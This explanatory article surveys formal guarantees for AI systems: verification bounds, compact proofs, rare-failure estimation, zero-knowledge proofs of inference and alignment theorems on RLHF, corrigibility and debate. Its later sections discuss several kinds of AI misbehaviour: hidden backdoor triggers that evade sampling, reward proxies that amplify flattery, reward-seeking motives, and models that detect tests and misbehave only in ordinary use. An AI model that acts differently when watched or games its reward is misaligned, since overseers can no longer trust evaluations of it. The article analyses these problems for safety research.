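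In the finished model, removing components with higher estimated λ tended to change the predictions more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On ordinary text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16, although the researchers hadn't identified the circuit for such text.

They also examined whether the two kinds of measurement change at the same time during training. They measured the geometry by the total steepness of the loss around a component. From one point in training to the next, changes in steepness had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that component. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own effect with the median effect over all components. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend in the whole model, so steepness is a poor guide to when a particular part develops.

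The number of directions in which the loss is steep is closer to what λ measures. Changes in this number correlated at 0.47 with changes in the removal effect for components outside the circuit, but at 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a component in the circuit grows by acting more strongly in directions that already mattered, which increases the total steepness but not the number of steep directions.

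Their results also cast doubt on earlier estimates of λ for large models. With the usual settings, the estimator moves each weight by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions. A pull toward the trained weights that is strong enough to prevent this outweighs the information from the loss. When Ji and colleagues used only settings that preserved the predictions, the estimate kept growing as they raised the counterpart of β, instead of levelling off at λ as the theory requires. Published estimates for billion-parameter models may therefore track real changes during training without being close to λ.

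### From Bayesian learning to actual training

The theorems assume that the samples are independent, the loss is a sufficiently smooth function of the weights, and n is very large. They also require a technical condition on how much the loss varies between samples, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether real data satisfy it. Because tokens within a text depend on each other, Urdshals and colleagues treat each context-length block of text as a single sample, which is reasonable for the early training on shuffled text.

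A more basic problem is that developers train models with *stochastic gradient descent*, not Bayesian learning. This method starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss on a small batch of data. It follows one path, so it could stop at a solution with a tiny posterior probability or never come near the most probable one.

Proponents reply with the hypothesis that, after a given number of steps, gradient descent favours the solutions that a Bayesian learner would favour after some number of samples, and that this number of samples grows as training continues. The order of solutions in Carroll's experiment fits this hypothesis, as do the steps in Chen's toy network and the shifts in the bracket experiment. Wang and Murfet also cite 2021 work by Chris Mingard and colleagues as support, but they call the link "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

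Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to a lower estimated λ and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most cases. This suggests that gradient descent tends to find solutions with low λ. But the Bayesian posterior depends only on the model, the data and the initial probabilities, so the learning rate, batch size and momentum must affect which solution training selects in a way that the free-energy formula leaves out. The bracket models also learned different rules from the same data, depending partly on their random starting weights, whereas a Bayesian learner with enough data would put nearly all the probability on the rule with the lower λ.

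The theorems are even further from covering reinforcement learning, whose dynamics need a separate theory. The model's actions determine what data it sees next, so there is no fixed source of independent samples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this a further challenge, and suggest building on Bayesian statistics for dependent data and on known links between reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference. Urdshals and colleagues say their framework doesn't yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Companies use these later stages of training to turn a text predictor into an assistant with particular values, so the theory is weakest for the part of training that matters most to the alignment argument.

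## Proofs about the network's weights and computation

Once training ends, a network's weights are fixed, so it computes a specific mathematical function of its input. One can try to prove properties of that function regardless of how training produced it. A separate kind of proof shows that a server evaluated the function its operator claims it did.

### Pushing a set of inputs through the layers

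A *neural-network verifier* takes a whole set of inputs and calculates limits for every number inside the network, a method called *bound propagation*. In its simplest form, the method gives each number an interval. To calculate the lower limit of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. Many networks also use ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

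Suppose a tiny network decides whether the online shop should pass a complaint to an employee. The shop passes it on if the network's output y is above 0.1. The input x is between 0.4 and 0.6.

1. The first unit computes a = ReLU(2x), which is between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. The second computes b = ReLU(3x − 1), which is between 0.2 and 0.8.
3. The output is y = a − b, so it is between 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.

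The interval calculation gives y a lower limit of 0, so the proof fails. The property is still true, because y = 2x − (3x − 1) = 1 − x, which is never below 0.4. The calculated limit is too low because it combines the lowest a, at x = 0.4, with the highest b, at x = 0.6.

*Linear bounds* avoid this mistake by keeping each number as a formula in x for as long as possible. Here they give exactly 1 − x, since both units stay positive. ReLU bends at 0, so if a unit's input z can range from −1 to 1, the verifier has to enclose ReLU between two straight lines, such as 0 and (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the upper line is at 0.5 while the true value is 0, and such errors carry over into the next layer.

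A verifier can also split the input set in half and bound y on each half separately. Using plain intervals, it finds that y is between 0.3 and 0.8 for x from 0.4 to 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.7 for the other half, which is enough to prove the property. But a language model represents each token by hundreds or thousands of numbers, and halving the range of each of 1,000 numbers gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

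### Why attention and depth loosen the bounds

In the example, the true range of y is 0.2 wide but the interval is 1.0 wide. If every layer made the interval five times too wide, 12 layers would make it about 244 million times too wide.

Attention layers make transformers harder to verify. An *attention* layer gives every earlier token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the tokens' values. If there are two tokens, each with a score between −1 and 1, either weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. If both tokens have the value 10, their weighted average must be 10, but interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately, so it only shows that the average is between 2.4 and 17.6. The scores are also products of two numbers that both depend on the input. Linear formulas can't represent such products exactly, so some looseness remains whichever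 bounds the verifier uses.

Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published the first verifier for transformers in 2020. They used classifiers with up to three layers, which label a review as positive or negative, and proved that the label stays the same when the numbers representing one or two words change slightly. In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and colleagues verified transformers with 12 layers by using shapes called zonotopes, which record that several numbers depend on the same uncertain input. The changes they could prove harmless to the label were on average 28 times larger than with the earlier method. They also proved that some labels stay the same no matter which words are replaced with listed synonyms.

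These networks were tiny compared with a modern language model. Smoothing can certify the same property for much larger classifiers, but only with a stated confidence. Neither result covers text that a model writes. A small change to the input may change one output token, which the model then reads before choosing the next, so the verifier would have to track a rapidly growing set of possible texts. Kezins and colleagues avoided most of the layers by defining the box of inputs for their harmful prompts late in the network, but then nobody knows exactly which prompts the box contains. Exact verification is computationally hard in general, so better software won't remove the difficulty entirely.

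### Shorter proofs from an explanation of the network

Understanding how a network works might let a verifier avoid treating its weights as arbitrary numbers. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on a toy task called Max-of-K, in which a one-layer transformer must return the largest of K numbers.

The model's input is four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this is the longest proof. The shortest proof takes no computation, but it shows only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any model. A useful proof takes less computation than running every input and still guarantees an accuracy above 0%.

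The trained model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use this explanation to handle inputs in groups, such as those that share the same largest, second-largest and last numbers. This makes at most 64³ (about 262,000) groups, and the proof uses the worst case for everything else about the inputs in each group. Larger groups make the proof shorter still, but they also make the worst cases worse, which lowers the certified accuracy.

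*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on accuracy. A wrong explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false, so the bound also measures how good the explanation is. Jason Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and for a given length, more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

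The researchers found no way to substantially shorten the part of the proof that covers the *OV circuit*, which determines what a token contributes to the output once the model attends to it. The circuit roughly copies the number, but its weights match that explanation only approximately, and the errors have no pattern that would help in a proof. The proof therefore has to cover the worst case, in which every error pushes the output in the harmful direction. With 1,000 errors of 0.01 each, the worst total is 10, whereas errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.3. Jason Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors", and it presumably gets worse in deeper networks, where one layer's errors feed into the next.

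Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input, and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is progress on a harder task, but a threefold speedup would be of little use for a language model, whose inputs are all possible prompts.

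### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, proposes dropping the worst-case assumption. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described the idea in 2022 and called it *heuristic arguments*.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when two of its internal units are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. From these figures alone, one can prove only that the model misbehaves on at most 1% of inputs, because the units might always be active together. In a heuristic argument, one assumes the units are independent until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise, and estimates the rate as 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If somebody then points out that both units respond to the same word, the estimate goes up. A valid proof never needs such revision, but the estimate may be much closer to the true rate, and anyone can inspect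 its reasoning. Jason Gross and colleagues suggest such typical-case guarantees as a way around the structureless errors they encountered.

Analyzing a network's weights and computation can help estimate the probability of rare outputs, since ordinary sampling needs billions of answers to find a one-in-a-billion failure. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared two ways of estimating such probabilities with far fewer runs of the model.

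*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a rare failure by drawing suspicious inputs more often than they naturally occur and giving them less weight to compensate. If a trigger phrase naturally appears in one prompt in a million, and the sampler puts it into half of them, each failure with that phrase counts as 2 × 10⁻⁶ of a failure. The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate the probability of failure. If the model outputs a forbidden token only when the token's score is at least six standard deviations above average, and the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability is about one in a billion.

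They tested both methods on transformers with one, two or four layers, for tokens with true probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. Both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that cause the failure, and someone who plants a secret trigger in a model can make the trigger practically impossible to find. Extrapolation needs no such input, so ARC wants better methods of that kind. However, a hidden trigger may have no visible effect on the distribution of ordinary values, and the fitted tail would then be badly wrong.

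### The retreat from full explanation

Compact proofs need an explanation of the whole computation, but Anthropic's interpretability team, the researchers most likely to produce one for large models, no longer focuses mainly on fully understanding neural networks. The team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026).

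A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but there are also practical reasons to study them. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported a similar trend in its own models. Lindsey also mentions real incidents, including cyberattacks on outside systems, where investigators needed to find out why a model acted as it did. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

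Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disagrees with this turn. It argues that the older programme is still viable, and points to networks trained with few connections, whose circuits are simpler and easier to test rigorously. That may be the better route to compact proofs. But the companies need a monitor now, and a partial explanation can be good enough for that.

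### Proving which model gave the answer

A customer who pays for a large model over the internet can't see whether a smaller one wrote the answer. The provider could prove it by publishing the weights and letting the customer repeat the calculation, but the weights are valuable and most customers lack the hardware. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the customer without revealing the weights. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes the usual procedure:

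1. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. It sends each answer with a proof that a model with those weights produced it.
3. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, which takes far less work than running the model.

Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, and a trick with random numbers makes this cheap to check. Suppose the server claims that

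(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon separates the rows. The checker picks a random number z, say 10, and combines the entries of the result with powers of z: 19 + 22 × 10 + 43 × 100 + 50 × 1,000 = 54,539. The same combination calculated from the two original matrices is

(1 + 3z²)(5 + 6z) + (2 + 4z²)(7 + 8z) = 301 × 65 + 402 × 87 = 54,539

If the server had changed 22 to 23, the first figure would be 54,549 and the two figures wouldn't match. A false 2 × 2 result can pass the check for at most three values of z, so choosing z at random from an enormous range almost always exposes it. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the proof needs roughly two million constraints instead of a billion.

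The server must commit to its result before it learns z. In practice, software derives z from a fingerprint of the result, so the two sides don't need to exchange messages. The guarantee therefore depends on cryptographic assumptions as well as on the software. In Wang's system, the guarantee applies to a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because the proof can't handle ordinary decimal arithmetic directly.

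### What these proofs cost

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that generating such proofs typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original inference. They cite zkLLM, a system from 2024 that takes about 15 minutes to prove one inference for a model with up to 13 billion parameters.

Newer systems are faster. *NANOZK* proves each layer separately, so several machines can share the work. When proving every layer would take too long, it can prove only the most influential ones, but the customer then has no proof for the rest. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers every token of an answer and raises the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute by using several machines.

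In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick. This model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and the prover has to process only those.

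| System | Model | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Up to 13 billion parameters | About 15 minutes per proof | Not given |
| *NANOZK* | Size of GPT-2 | 43 seconds per proof | 0.023 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 6,600 tokens a minute | About 17 seconds for 1,024 tokens |

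The tests used different hardware, so the table gives only a rough comparison. FlashProve ran on a single H100 GPU. Committing to the weights took another 39 minutes, but a provider has to do this only once for about 16 million requests.

Proving an answer with FlashProve still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, and up to 94 times under heavy load. No company will do this for every customer. But a customer could ask for proofs of one answer in a hundred, chosen at random after the answers arrive. This would add roughly 72% to the GPU time and would soon catch a provider that often substituted a cheaper model.

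The FlashProve team also used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning that nobody can feasibly produce a valid proof of a false claim. The release includes a slow verifier covered by the Lean proofs and a fast one in C++ for everyday use, and the two agreed on every test. However, Pogorelec reports that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly, and that a person has to compare them. The program that generates the proofs isn't formally verified. An error in it can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it might reveal something about the weights.

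### A cheaper check with a weaker guarantee

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a few random steps. The server commits to every intermediate value of its computation. The client then picks a random output unit, asks for its value and the values that feed into it, and recalculates the unit's value with the correct weights. The client repeats this check on one of the units that feed into the output unit, and continues back to the input.

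Single random checks don't work because, in tests, the differences between two models appeared mostly in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. Following a path all the way back ties the output to the input, which the server can't change.

In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method caught every substitution of a very different model. Several attempts to forge the intermediate values also failed. But nobody has proved that a cleverer forgery would fail, and the revealed values leak information about the model. The method suits audits, where catching a provider once is enough, even if it cheats many times. If each false answer had a 10% chance of detection, the chance of missing all of 50 such answers would be 0.5%.

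An exact check is also possible when two servers run the same model and at least one is honest. If the servers disagree, a referee repeatedly halves the range of steps to find the first one where their computations differ, then recalculates only that step. For a computation of seven billion steps, the search takes about 33 halvings.

### A genuine answer can still be wrong

A zero-knowledge proof can establish beyond reasonable doubt that the right model produced a given output, but not that the output is true or appropriate. If a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that the return period is 60 days when it is really 30, the proof is still valid. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the technique as a defence against secret substitutions and tampering, and as a possible way to check that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

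Proving which weights produced an answer could also make other guarantees more useful. BEAVER's bounds hold only for particular weights, and conformal thresholds may fail after a change in numerical precision. An outside evaluator who certifies a model currently can't know whether customers receive the same one. If the provider committed to the weights and proved that each answer came from them, the evaluator's certificate would apply to the model in use, provided that the proof also covered the decoding settings.

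### The software around the model

A proof about the weights doesn't cover the software that runs the model and delivers its answers. Providers usually run requests from many customers on the same GPU, and a bug could put one customer's text into another's answer even if the model itself is faultless. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a new ARIA-funded project at Imperial College London and EPFL to build serving software with machine-checked proofs against such errors. Keystone depends on AI agents to write most of the proofs, on the principle that the agents don't need to be trusted if a machine checks their work.

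Other proposals concern theft of the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design meant to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. The design divides the data centre into zones, connects them with devices that let data pass in only one direction, and calls for formal verification of the protocols between zones.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests verified limits on how much data a machine or an AI agent can send out. A 400-billion-parameter model takes up about 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. If no more than one gigabyte a day can leave the network, copying the model out takes over a year, even for a thief who controls all the outgoing traffic. Compressing the weights to two bits each would shorten this to 100 days. The proof needs an accurate description of the network and every cable that leaves the building, but no theory of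 the model's goals or how it works.

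## What has been proved about alignment with human values

A limit on what leaves a data centre holds whatever the model's goals are, but a theorem about alignment has to specify what those goals should be. Nobody has a formula for human values, so researchers prove theorems about a stand-in, such as a numerical score, a set of requirements, acceptance of shutdown, or a human judge's answers to simple questions. Each theorem also depends on a strong assumption about the model, its training or the people involved.

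### Rewards with a penalty

Companies usually teach a model human preferences in two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to score answers as these people would. The language model then trains by reinforcement learning to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the *base model* it started as. For each prompt, the aim is to maximise

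average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

where β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple formula:

new(y | x) = base(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the online shop's base model gives a right answer and a wrong answer with probability 50% each, the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the right answer's probability by e², or 7.39, and the wrong answer's by 1. After rescaling, the right answer has a probability of 88.1% and the wrong one 11.9%. A reward of 5 for the right answer would lower the wrong answer's probability to about 0.005%. But this kind of training can't rule out a bad answer, as a mask can, because the multiplier is never zero when rewards are finite.

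Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove exactly how much reward the best solution gains:

gain in average reward = β × ( KL(new ‖ base) + KL(base ‖ new) )

In the example this is 0.5 × (0.328 + 0.434) = 0.381, which matches the rise in average reward from 0.5 to 0.881. To prove the general result, we take logarithms in the formula for the new model, which shows that the reward equals β ln(new/base) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the base model's average reward from the new model's cancels the constant and leaves β times the sum of the two divergences.

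The theorem holds for any model and any reward, provided that training finds the best solution. In tests on safety and summarisation, two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained far less reward than the theorem allows at the same divergence. Best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest score, came close to the limit, but it has to generate N answers to every question.

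The theorem uses the reward to represent human values, and it holds for a bad reward as well as a good one. Suppose the reward model scores the wrong answer at 1.5 because it sounds more confident. With β = 5, the wrong answer's probability rises from 50% to 52%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 73%, and with β = 0.1 to 99%. As β falls, the *proxy reward*, the score the model trains on, rises, while the reward that people care about falls towards zero.

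Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive a formula for this loss in which the proxy's error appears as e^(error/β), so a weaker penalty (a smaller β) can greatly magnify a small error. But if the proxy scored the right answer at 0.2 and the wrong one at 0, weakening the penalty would bring the model closer to always being right, because the proxy would still rank the two answers correctly.

They also prove that averaging n reward models brings the result closer to what the true reward would give, with an error that shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. The proof depends on the reward models being right on average. If they all learned from people who prefer flattering answers, the average will favour flattery too, however many models it includes.

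### Many requirements for one intention

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes *Aligned-PAC*, a framework that describes an intention through many separate requirements instead of trying to perfect a single score. Each requirement, or proxy, has three parts: a loss, a distribution of examples, and the highest acceptable average loss, τ. The shop might allow its assistant to misstate the terms in at most 2% of answers about returns and to be rude in at most 1% of answers to angry customers.

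The stand-in for the shop's intention is a probability distribution over all such requirements. The goal is a model that minimises

P( average loss on a requirement's examples > τ )

for a requirement drawn from that distribution. A model can't make up for failing one requirement by doing better than necessary on another. This matters because a good average can hide rare failures. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example, a self-driving car has a separate requirement for rare obstacles, with its own examples, so it can't pass just by imitating people well on wide, empty roads.

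One theorem gives a test for a finished model. The tester draws 120 fresh requirements at random, tries the model on 35 examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold for every requirement. A model that violates more than 5% of all requirements by more than 10 percentage points passes with probability at most 5%. Each draw has at least a 0.05 chance of picking one of these requirements, and 35 examples reveal the violation at least half of the time, so the model fails on each draw with probability at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The probability that it passes all 120 is then at most 0.975¹²⁰, or about 0.048.

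With that margin, an assistant that should be rude at most 1% of the time could be rude 11% of the time without counting as a violation. Cutting the margin to one point takes about 3,500 examples per requirement instead of 35. The theorem also allows the model to fail 5% of the requirements, which may include the most important one.

Another theorem is about a training procedure called proxy-boosting. The procedure trains a model, measures how well it meets each requirement, gives more weight to the requirements the model fails, and trains again. It keeps all the models and picks one at random each time someone uses the system. With high probability, this mixture meets every training requirement on average, though an individual model in it may not.

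The proof assumes that some single model meets every requirement by a margin, and that training comes close to the best possible weighted average loss in every round, whatever the weights. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't claim that ordinary training always satisfies it. The method could also take a lot of computation. For 100 requirements and a net margin of 0.1, the formula gives about 24,000 rounds, each of which produces a new model.

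The training theorem covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success will extend to other requirements, although the testing procedure can check this for a particular model. The specification gap also remains, because a harm nobody thought of has probability zero in the distribution. They suggest using AI agents to look for missing requirements, but warn that the agents may have the same blind spots as the model.

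### Unknown rewards and self-made rewards

Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a system can learn what people want from labelled answers alone. The base model writes k answers to a prompt, people mark the good ones, and the system must learn to pick a good answer to a new prompt. If each answer is good with probability at least 0.3, 16 answers include a good one at least 99% of the time.

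Whether the system can learn to find it depends on the *alignment dimension* of the set of reward functions people might have. This is the largest number of answer pairs for which every combination of verdicts is possible, where a verdict labels one answer in a pair good and the other bad. Suppose people want either only short answers or only long ones. Two pairs, each containing a short and a long answer, have four combinations of verdicts, but only two are possible here, because people will prefer either the short answer in both pairs or the long answer in both. The dimension is therefore 1, and one verdict on such a pair shows which length people want.

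Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when the dimension is finite. They represent values as a function that classifies every answer as either good or bad, and they assume that this function belongs to a set known in advance and that people's labels match it. They also assume that the base model gives good answers often enough on practically every prompt. A finite dimension could still be too large for any realistic amount of labelled data.

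*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that need no labels because they reward themselves. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. With β = 0.5, the best solution is to cube every probability and rescale. A model that gives two answers 60% and 40% moves to 77% and 23% after one round, and to 97% and 3% after two.

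Fu and colleagues prove that if a model starts out unsure of its answers, a single round can fail, leaving its favourite answer with a probability of 50% or less. They also prove that the influence of a poor start fades exponentially over repeated rounds. Both proofs assume that the model always keeps some minimum confidence in its favourite answer. These results are about a model becoming consistent with itself and don't involve human values. If the answer that started at 60% was wrong, the model still becomes confident in it. The method may still be useful in areas like mathematics, where a good model's favourite answer is usually right.

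### Accepting correction and shutdown

A developer who can't specify human values may settle for a *corrigible* AI system, which accepts correction and shutdown. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues listed five conditions for corrigibility: the system must shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not try to cause its own shutdown, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Holtman proved that a safety layer can make an agent accept changes to its goals in a large class of simulated worlds, as long as nothing in them is strong enough to break the layer.

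In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replaces the agent's single goal with five scores, in order of importance: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. In the basic version, the agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or shut itself down. The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights are far enough apart that the lower-ranked scores can't outweigh deference.

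Suppose the weights are 10 for deference, 8 for the off switch, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 1 for the task. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting at once scores −1, so waiting gains 20 points over acting on deference. If the task's value lies between −1 and 1, acting at once could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task. It could gain nothing for the off switch, since waiting leaves the switch working. These gains total at most 19, which is less than 20, so the agent always waits. If the task's value could range from −3 to 3, the total could reach 23 and the proof would fail.

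The conclusion is close to what the designer built into the agent, which earns points for waiting. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do harm and that a beneficial agent can be incorrigible. The proof that people benefit, or are at least no worse off, assumes that the overseer always presses the off switch when continuing looks worse than stopping.

A real system would have to learn the five scores from data. Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation by a constant times the errors in the scores and in the agent's planning. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error over all possible situations. That assumption is much stronger and harder to check, because tests can measure the average error on a sample but not the largest error over all situations.

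The theorem for agents that act over many steps has conditions that are even harder to meet. The agent values a reward one step later at γ times a reward now, where γ is the discount factor. Every safety margin must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the weights, with the last weight multiplied by the bound on the task's value. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while S is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a low discount factor hardly plans ahead. The bound on violations also grows at least ninefold with each step, so after ten steps it is hundreds of millions of times the learning error.

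These proofs describe agents that maximise a formula somebody wrote down, but language models aren't built that way. Nayebi suggests estimating the scores from quantities developers can measure, though these would again be proxies. For example, deference could be estimated from the probability of the stop token, and truthfulness from a comparison with retrieved facts.

### What an honest debater can do

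People can judge simple claims more reliably than complicated ones. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer until they reach a point that a human judge can check. The judge's answer to each simple question stands in for human values.

Suppose the shop asks a model whether 10,000 past refunds all followed its terms. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, analyse debates like this:

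1. Debater A writes out every step of its reasoning, with a decision on each refund.
2. Debater B points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. An employee checks only that step.

If A is honest, every step passes the check. If A's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can find it by redoing the work. The honest side provably wins with little more computation than the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task.

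The theorem also has a version for judges who disagree with one another. In this version, A predicts how many people would make a given judgement, for example that three quarters would call a study flawed. If B objects, a sample of people decides the dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked this version in Lean. The theorem requires that small changes in people's judgements change the final answer only slightly. The number of judgements is constant but can be very large. It is about 20 million in a favourable case with the constants in the published protocol, though the Lean version uses different constants.

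The main assumption is that A can write out an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. Dropping it leads to the problem that Beth Barnes named *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. Suppose A claims that a huge number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but finding a factor would take longer than anyone can wait. A divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but B can't tell which, and so loses to a false argument.

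*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to prevent this. B, the estimator, now gives only a probability for each smaller claim. A, the prover, has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of 100 ranges contains a factor and nobody knows which, B gives each range a 1% chance. A cannot find a probability that is far off, and so gains almost nothing.

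The theorem has one part for each side:

- An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer all the smaller claims and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in those claims hardly affect the conclusion.
- An honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gains low, even if the argument is unstable, with computation comparable to the prover's.

"Comparable" has a technical meaning here. The estimator's work grows by a factor of eight with each additional claim per step, so ten claims alone multiply it by about a billion. The second part holds only on average over questions. The stability requirement also excludes some true arguments, so an honest prover whose only argument is unstable will lose. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. A revision in July 2026 fixed the mistake.

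In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) obtain a stronger guarantee from a simpler protocol. Suppose A supports a claim by saying that 66 of 99 published papers back it, when a majority would be enough. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must fail to support it, so B has about a one in four chance of catching a bad one by picking one of them at random. If A had said that 50 papers back the claim, a single bad one could overturn the result, and B would probably miss it. The protocol therefore lets B win immediately by showing that an argument is too sensitive.

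When the argument has five levels of claims like this, B has at least about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a false answer in each debate, so about 3,000 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking everything would mean examining 99⁵ claims, or more than nine billion. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the judge's answers to questions are the only information available about how the judge decides.

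All three theorems treat the judge's answers as correct, apart from random disagreement in one version. If most people share a prejudice, the side that agrees with it counts as honest. The theorems are about the best strategies in a game, and they don't guarantee that training will find those strategies or that a model that is honest in debates will be honest elsewhere.

### Why tests don't close the gap

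Watching how the trained model behaves can't always fill these gaps, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that trained on a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, but observers can't tell which it learned until someone moves the coin.

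A language model that reasons before answering could write "this will help the customer" or "this will please the grader" and then give the same answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, both texts get the same reward. Training then leaves the odds between them the same as in the base model, according to the formula for the best solution, and a test of the answer alone can't distinguish them.

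Models can also recognise when they are being tested. According to OpenAI, this has already affected the results of alignment tests that rely on behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it doesn't classify as tests, and in none of the cases it does. If it correctly classifies 96% of test cases and never mistakes ordinary use for a test, its failure rate is 0.04% in tests and 1% in ordinary use. A sample of 3,000 test answers would contain no failures about 30% of the time, and the tester would then certify a failure rate of at most 0.1%. That bound would be correct for tests, but the failure rate in ordinary use would be ten times higher. The bound carries over to ordinary use only if test cases and real cases are exchangeable, which they aren't when the model behaves differently in cases it classifies as tests.

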